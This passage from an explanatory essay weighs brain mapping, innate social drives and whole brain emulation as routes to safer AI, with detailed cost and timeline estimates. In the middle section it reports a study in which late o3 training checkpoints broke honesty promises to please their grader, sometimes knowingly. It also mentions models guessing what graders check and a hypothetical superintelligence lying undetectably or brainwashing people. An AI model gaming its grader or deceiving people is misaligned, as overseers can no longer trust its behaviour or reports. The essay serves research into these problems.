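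His preferred plan for now is to build a truth-loving AGI that would work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, then discuss the options with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives seem even worse to him. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, though he cannot prove it. Understanding human drives would give builders of brain-like AGI a starting point, but they would still need a design that works.

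### Cruelty, indifference and power

Human drives also produce cruelty, so Byrnes would not copy them all. He would leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and the rewards for hurting enemies. He suspects that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would make A small and weaken all four social rewards while leaving drives such as hunger at full strength. If he is right, sociopathy results from social rewards that are too weak, and engineers could set them higher in an AI.

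This is a weaker answer to tribalism. Approval Reward makes people adopt the norms of those they admire, whether those norms favour honesty or ruthlessness. It can also lead them to punish outsiders to impress their friends. Keeping F positive would stop an AI from enjoying the punishment for its own sake, but the AI might still do it to win approval, depending largely on whose approval it wanted.

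People are also often indifferent to weaker or very different beings. They rarely worry about bacteria, and a superhuman AI might see humans similarly. Byrnes thinks human sympathy depends on innate detectors, whose effects spread through learning and culture. Engineers could build detectors that respond specifically to people, but an AI could still learn to stop seeing people as people, as humans do when they dehumanise one another.

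Arousal raises a further difficulty because it depends on how much an encounter matters. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolised him. People might matter as little to a superhuman AI if they could neither help nor harm it. Engineers could fix arousal at a high value for everyone, but then the AI could not use it to tell a minor annoyance from an emergency and would need another way to set priorities.

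The hardest problem may be the power a superintelligent AI would have. Byrnes presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into giving it. The optimist answers that Byrnes also avoids lies that nobody would mind, and happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident he is right, so his honesty seems to depend more on pride than on fear.

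Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motivation system is set up correctly. His main evidence is introspection by one unusually scrupulous person, who has never had that much power. He also argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI should be able to as well. That makes success possible in principle, but people normally act among others who can resist them, and a single superhuman AI might face no one who can.

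### Models that side with their grader

AI companies already have trouble with the motives that reward produces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied whether models learn to pursue high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their work. This motive is difficult to detect because it produces the same behaviour as a motive to do what developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

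The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict between the two. They took two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a behaviour X while the company's leaders prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy did X:

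gap = R(grader wants X, leaders want the opposite) − R(leaders want X, grader wants the opposite)

R is the rate of X, so a positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

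They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
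| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and still did what it thought the grader rewarded. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some sets than others. Training a different OpenAI model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

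The o3 figures come from unreleased versions that had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues mostly tested programming. But they review signs of the same tendency in newer models. For example, early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. More training on varied tasks may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the full reward.

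Two mathematical accounts suggest that more variety could even make it worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. If a company spreads 1,000 training episodes evenly over 100 kinds of task, for example, a habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in at most 10 episodes, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000.

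This is good evidence that reward design is a current problem, but weaker evidence about whether the brain has the solution. A model that tries to please its grader somewhat resembles a person with strong Approval Reward and little else, so copying that drive alone could make the problem worse. Sympathy Reward is more promising in this respect because it depends on how someone seems to feel, whether or not they are judging the AI. Engineers would still have to stop the AI from manipulating whatever detects those feelings.

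### Whether language models need a human drive

Marblestone argues in Asterisk that AI has three main ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less, so neuroscience may have more to offer there. In the proposal published by IFP, he and Payne worry that AI agents with antisocial goals will soon carry out long tasks across the internet and in the physical world.

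Højmark and colleagues' results partly support Payne and Marblestone's claim that training on people's ratings seems to leave hidden goals untouched, since a model can behave well for the wrong reason. But reward training clearly changed the o3 models' motives, because they sided more with the grader as training went on. Payne and Marblestone also don't explain how to turn a map of a vole's reward circuits into a training signal for a language model. Engineers would have to find where the model represents a user's feelings, compute a reward from that, and keep the model from learning to distort it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also considers training AI systems directly on brain data, which would not require working out the reward circuit first.

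Reward may also matter less for these models than for brain-like AGI. In the title of a July 2026 post, Byrnes describes language models as "(still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL" (reinforcement learning). If so, much of their decency probably comes from the human writing they imitate, and a better reward function would change only part of what drives them.

Language models already know a great deal about human values from that writing, but a brain map could still be useful because an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Sociopaths, for example, can be good at winning pity, and the late version of o3 broke its promises even when it recognised the conflict. A model's knowledge from text could be very useful to Byrnes's plan, because engineers could look for the model's concepts of human feelings and connect a reward to them. They might then need only the general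 principle of the brain's circuit, and could leave out many details that a connectome would provide.

Developers can also improve a model's behaviour without neuroscience. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases much like the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

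A model that scores well on a test may be behaving well only because it expects a grader to reward it. Researchers could help to settle this by combining the two studies' methods. They could train one model on ethical advice and another with a sympathy-like reward, then give each false information about what its grader rewards. If the first model kept its promises as reliably as the second, there would be little reason to wait for brain maps before improving language models.

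## Would emulations come in time, and could anyone afford to run them?

Building an emulation requires a brain map, so emulations would arrive later than the maps. In the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that emulations will come after AGI and cost far more to run than they are worth. The memo's estimates are deliberately rough. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with them and wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the arithmetic.

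### The rules are harder than the scan

An emulation needs a scan of one person's brain and a set of rules for how neurons respond to signals and change over time. Once software has traced the scan, the result would take up about 2 petabytes, assuming about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. That is about a millionth of the space the images need.

The slower a brain process is, the less researchers know about its rules. They understand well how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen over minutes and hours, or appear and disappear over days and weeks. Most brain models leave out these slower changes, so an emulation of a human brain built the same way might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

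Small mistakes in the slow rules could also change who the copy is. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a lack of sleep badly disrupts memory. djbinder infers from this that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on long-term medication, or even be "effectively drunk or insane". The evidence is suggestive, but it does not separate slow processes from fast ones, since benzodiazepines, another of djbinder's examples, impair memory by strengthening fast inhibitory signals.

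Researchers could learn the slow rules by growing human neurons from stem cells, stimulating them, preserving them at a chosen moment and measuring their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature. Each measurement destroys the cell, so it shows only one moment. One measurement would cost $30 to $100, a million would cost about $100 million in all, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

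Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the full plasticity rules, and researchers have not yet done so for even one type of neuron. They needed only hundreds of recordings to describe the classic rule for one type of synapse. They could also simulate the molecules instead of measuring real neurons. Each simulated measurement would cost an estimated $20,000 to $2 million if programmers adapted the software to run on graphics chips, which they have not yet done, and 10 to 100 times more with current methods. Each simulation would show the whole process rather than one moment, and better algorithms could make it much cheaper. Either way, most of the expense would come only once, since people probably differ much more in their wiring than in these rules.

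### What AGI could not hurry

If AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the tracing, programming and experimental design, the remaining work would be physical, and most of it would have to be done one step after another.

| Step | Time with AGI's help |
|---|---|
| Work out the rules, using at least one batch of living neurons | 3–12 months |
| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and compare it with living mice | 2–4 months |
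| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

Together, these steps take 7 to 20 months. The memo estimates about six months in a very optimistic case and more than a year in a realistic one, but its summary says "several years". A cautious team might also want to test its methods on monkeys first.

If scanning a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, finishing in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody has built. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Building the microscopes while other teams work out the rules would save time, but would mean spending billions of dollars before anyone knew which molecules the scan had to record.

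This is a good argument that emulation will follow AGI. Whether a year or two is too late depends on how long people have to make important decisions after AGI arrives, which the memo doesn't estimate. Emulations would miss the whole transition if AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, but they could still take part if that took ten years.

### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

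Schons gives the most detailed dates. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, most likely a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s.

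His budget for the human model is lower than the $100 billion he estimates elsewhere for the first human connectome alone, so he presumably expects mapping to become much cheaper. His model would also be of a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data and without anyone's memories. Copying a particular trustworthy person, which is what AI safety researchers want, would be harder.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives similar dates for small animals and a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 2026 the Allen Institute said human emulation was likely a few decades away. These forecasts are not independent evidence, because Schons led the report and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote it.

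Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is much more optimistic and has talked of emulating a mouse in about two years. That would leave very little time even to scan a whole mouse brain. Byrnes hopes Eon will produce a connectome but worries that it will struggle to turn one into an emulation. In 2023 he himself hoped only for maps, and a whole primate connectome in the 2020s now looks very unlikely, with three years left.

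### How fast AI is moving

METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software-based.

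At that pace it would double ten times in three years and reach about 27,000 hours, or nearly 14 working years. Three years from now is also the earliest date Schons gives for an emulated fish or fly. The trend could slow, and long software tasks with checkable answers are only part of what people mean by AGI. But human emulation is so far off that AGI could arrive first even if AI progress slowed a great deal. If each doubling took two years from now on, models would reach 27,000 hours by the end of 2046.

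AI progress may be speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase is probably due to AI helping with the research.

### If language models do not plateau

When Byrnes made his case for connectomics in 2023, he expected language models to keep improving but to plateau before they could radically transform the world. He thought that if he was wrong, they would reach AGI too soon for any other line of research to matter. METR's measurements show no plateau, so his forecast looks less likely than it did in 2023, though the approach could still stall before AGI.

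If language models reach AGI first, that AGI will not be brain-like, and its builders will not face the choice of innate drives that Byrnes most wants to inform. Having a human connectome ready in advance will also lose much of its purpose, because a different kind of AI will have arrived before emulations.

Part of his argument would still hold. A commenter on his essay warned that the first AGIs, even if well aligned, might invent and deploy new AGIs that were not. Some of these might learn as brains do, and someone would have to choose their reward functions. An explanation of human social drives could be useful then, though AGI could probably help produce one. The explanation might also suggest better rewards for language models, if engineers can find a way to apply it.

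If progress in language models stalls, AGI will come later and is more likely to be brain-like, so there will be more time to map brains and the maps will be more useful. Human emulation would come in time only if the stall were very long, but a funder who gives a stall even a 20 per cent chance might reasonably pay for some maps.

### What one emulation would cost to run

The memo's estimate starts from a fairly detailed model in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Each neuron has five compartments, synapses tire and recover, and the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. The number of operations per second is:

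neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The total is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, because synapses account for 98 per cent of it. The H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic would take about 209,000 chips. Moving the data would take more chips than the arithmetic. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every step means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second, and one H100 can move about 3,000. That would take about nine million chips, or 900,000 if clever programming reduced the traffic tenfold.

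Most of this work would be wasted, since neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike a second, the arithmetic for synapses falls 800-fold. The neurons still need continuous updates, so total arithmetic falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

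Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to keep every synapse ready even if it rarely uses it. The extra data for long-term learning bring the total to about 32 bytes per synapse:

170 trillion × 32 bytes ≈ 5.4 petabytes

Storing some of the numbers less precisely might reduce this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so that would fill about 44,000 chips. The memo's central estimate also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, which reduces the total to 2 petabytes. That would fill 25,000 chips, which djbinder rounds to 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

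The memo's main text describes deleting synapses as a possible further saving, but the appendix's figure of 20,000 already includes it. Nobody has tested deleting synapses in this kind of simulation. It seems especially risky when the aim is to preserve a person, because weak synapses may hold memories or be the starting point for new ones. Without deleting synapses, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

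| Assumption | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse 10,000 times a second | 400,000–1,000,000 | $0.8–2 million |
| Event-driven, all synapses kept | about 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Event-driven, some weak synapses deleted | about 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Event-driven, most synapses deleted | about 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Event-driven, all synapses kept, ten times as much data for each | about 400,000 | $800,000 |

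Programming style makes the largest difference, and event-driven methods already exist. The amount of data per synapse matters almost as much and is far less certain. If the slow rules depend on dozens of molecules at every synapse, memory needs would rise. Simpler neurons would save little, because synapses take up nearly all the memory. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, even with the simplest possible neurons.

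### How fast an emulation could think

Every chip has to finish one step before any chip can start the next. At human speed a step lasts 100 microseconds, and the neuron calculations take about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed a step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

Even that looks optimistic on the memo's own figures. If neurons averaged one spike a second and some synapses were deleted, an emulation running at human speed would have to move about 6 petabytes of data a second. In theory 20,000 H100s could move 60 petabytes a second, but because the data are scattered, they would manage only 10 to 30 per cent of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes. That is enough for one to three times human speed. If neurons averaged three spikes a second, the emulation might not reach human speed.

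To do centuries of thinking in a few years, emulations would have to run at least a hundred times faster than a human brain. At a hundred times, each step of the simulation would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to make a single hop in a modern supercomputer's network. Ordinary AI chips could not run emulations this fast, however many a project bought, though chips designed for the purpose might do better.

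The largest simulations so far have been much slower than real brains. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several early ones, and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) gives timings for the Fudan University model.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 simulator, rat scale | 58 million | 0.46 trillion | 65 seconds |
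| K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 41 minutes |
| Fudan University, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 seconds |

The Fudan timing applies when neurons fire seven times a second on average. Schons gives a slower figure of 120 seconds and explains that the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The team ran it on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation performed 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of what those nodes can do in theory, which suggests that arithmetic was not the main limit. The simulated neurons send many tiny messages, which use the computer's network inefficiently, so the team bundled messages together and sent some early.

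The team also saved memory by regenerating many synapses whenever the program needed them. This works because software generated the wiring in the first place, guided by MRI scans, and the same calculation gives the same synapses every time. No such calculation could regenerate a particular person's synapses, so an emulation would have to store them. The memory needed for this would probably be an emulation's main expense, and the largest simulation so far avoids it.

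### Whether the price rules emulations out

A senior specialist costs about $200 an hour. Even if an emulation ran five times faster than a person, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much. Purpose-built AI would cost even less than the specialist. The memo cites a forecast that the world's AI chips would equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That many chips could run 2,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of the chips could run 20.

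At these prices, emulations would be far too expensive to use as ordinary workers, but a government that needed someone it could trust could afford a few. Ten billion dollars would pay for about 28 of them for a year. If they think at roughly human speed, the government could hire 28 living people instead for a tiny fraction of the price. The emulations would therefore have to offer something those people could not, such as a mind that researchers can pause, inspect and run again.

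The estimate also uses today's prices for a technology that may be decades away. If hardware costs halved every three years, an hour of emulation would cost about $400 after 20 years. The two objections therefore weaken each other a little, because emulations would cost less the later they arrived. AI would also become cheaper, so emulations would still compete badly for ordinary work.

Studying an emulation would cost much less than employing one. To learn about human values, researchers could run an emulation slowly and keep its synapses in cheaper memory. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used have more than 9 petabytes of ordinary memory, enough for the 3.5 petabytes a complete set of synapses might need. Such a study still lacks the person's brain data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* likewise identifies experimental data, not hardware, as the main barrier to better models.

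### Whether AI speeds up connectomics

AI is already making connectomics faster. Google's tracing software replaces much of the proofreading, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI-based compression can shrink images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the data for a mouse brain from an exabyte to about 8 petabytes. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive much of the field's further progress.

The steps that AI does not speed up limit the gain. Proofreading made up 86 to 95 per cent of the Wellcome estimate for a mouse connectome, so software that did all of it would make the map 7 to 20 times cheaper. The laboratory would still have to stain, slice and image the brain, and better tracing would not make those steps cheaper. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of such steps, each of which can fail. AI could also help to design better gels and microscopes, but someone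 would still have to test them on tissue.

djbinder accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry would also bring emulation meaningfully closer, but thinks it unlikely before AGI. By then AI might also be speeding up its own development, so emulation would not necessarily catch up.

### What a pause would change

The memo finds emulation research most valuable if governments pause AI development. To estimate the benefit of getting emulations sooner, djbinder supposes that the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month. Emulations take T months to build, and earlier research brings them forward by Δ months. This matters only if the pause would have collapsed during the months saved. The chance of that is roughly:

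gain ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

If h is very small, the pause lasts long enough either way. If h is large, it collapses before emulations are ready, with or without the extra research. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the pause lasts as long on average as emulations take to build. It then equals:

maximum gain = Δ / (eT)

Here e is about 2.718. The memo sets T at 12 months, assuming AGI-level AI already exists and can help. It estimates that $100 million of research before AGI would save only 0.3 months, because later AI would redo most of the work. The maximum gain is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. The memo uses 0.3 per cent because the pause is unlikely to be exactly the length that gives this maximum.

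It then multiplies this by a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10 per cent chance of a pause if they are, and a 10 percentage point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Spending $100 million would therefore reduce existential risk by about three in a million. For a world of eight billion people, that is 24,000 lives saved in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each. This benefit is not trivial, but the memo compares the investment with other ways of reducing the same risk. On its figures, a first $10 million would be worth considering, but $1 billion would not.

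The inputs are guesses, and changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. The result also depends on when the pause begins. If governments stopped AI well before AGI, so that emulation took 20 years without its help, and funding cut that by two years, the maximum gain would be 24 / (2.718 × 240), or 3.7 per cent, about four times the earlier result. The formula measures only the value of finishing emulation sooner. In a long and stable pause, emulation would still happen only if somebody paid for it.

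A pause would therefore answer the objection that emulation comes too late, but not the doubts about its cost or the copy's sanity. It might also hinder emulation, because governments would probably enforce a pause by restricting large groups of AI chips, and a single emulation needs 20,000 chips or more. The project would need an exemption, and inspectors would have to be able to tell an emulated person from a forbidden AI.

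Emulation research might also do harm by speeding up AGI. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year remaining until AGI. This assumes that emulation is typical of the neuroscience relevant to AI, and that such neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress. Benson-Tilsen would reject the first assumption, because he thinks serious progress towards emulation is unusually likely to reveal what makes brains capable.

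### Why drive circuits have an easier deadline

Research on drives can be useful before it covers the whole brain. If neuroscientists explained how a mouse's brain turns touch into relief from loneliness, AI researchers could try the idea at once. An emulation that was nine-tenths complete, by contrast, might not be a sane person. Research on drives also doesn't require a copy of an individual, a complete set of slow learning rules or a building full of chips. Marblestone and Payne's proposal in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* relies on this kind of use. Even djbinder accepts that any useful findings about reward circuits would come long before a finished emulation.

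Emulations could still come too late. Payne's forecast would put the first mouse connectome at the end of 2029, and others expect it to take longer. Researchers would then need years of experiments to explain even a few drives. If AGI arrives within five years, most of that work will not be finished in time to influence how companies build it.

Collecting the data early might still be worthwhile. If later AI can redo most of the thinking that scientists do now, the slow physical measurements will be the hardest part for it to replace, and it could analyse a finished map as soon as it was capable enough. However, a map made now might omit a molecule that later turns out to matter. Nobody knows which molecules matter for a whole emulation, but researchers already know several of the peptides and receptors involved in social drives, so they can label those before scanning the brain.
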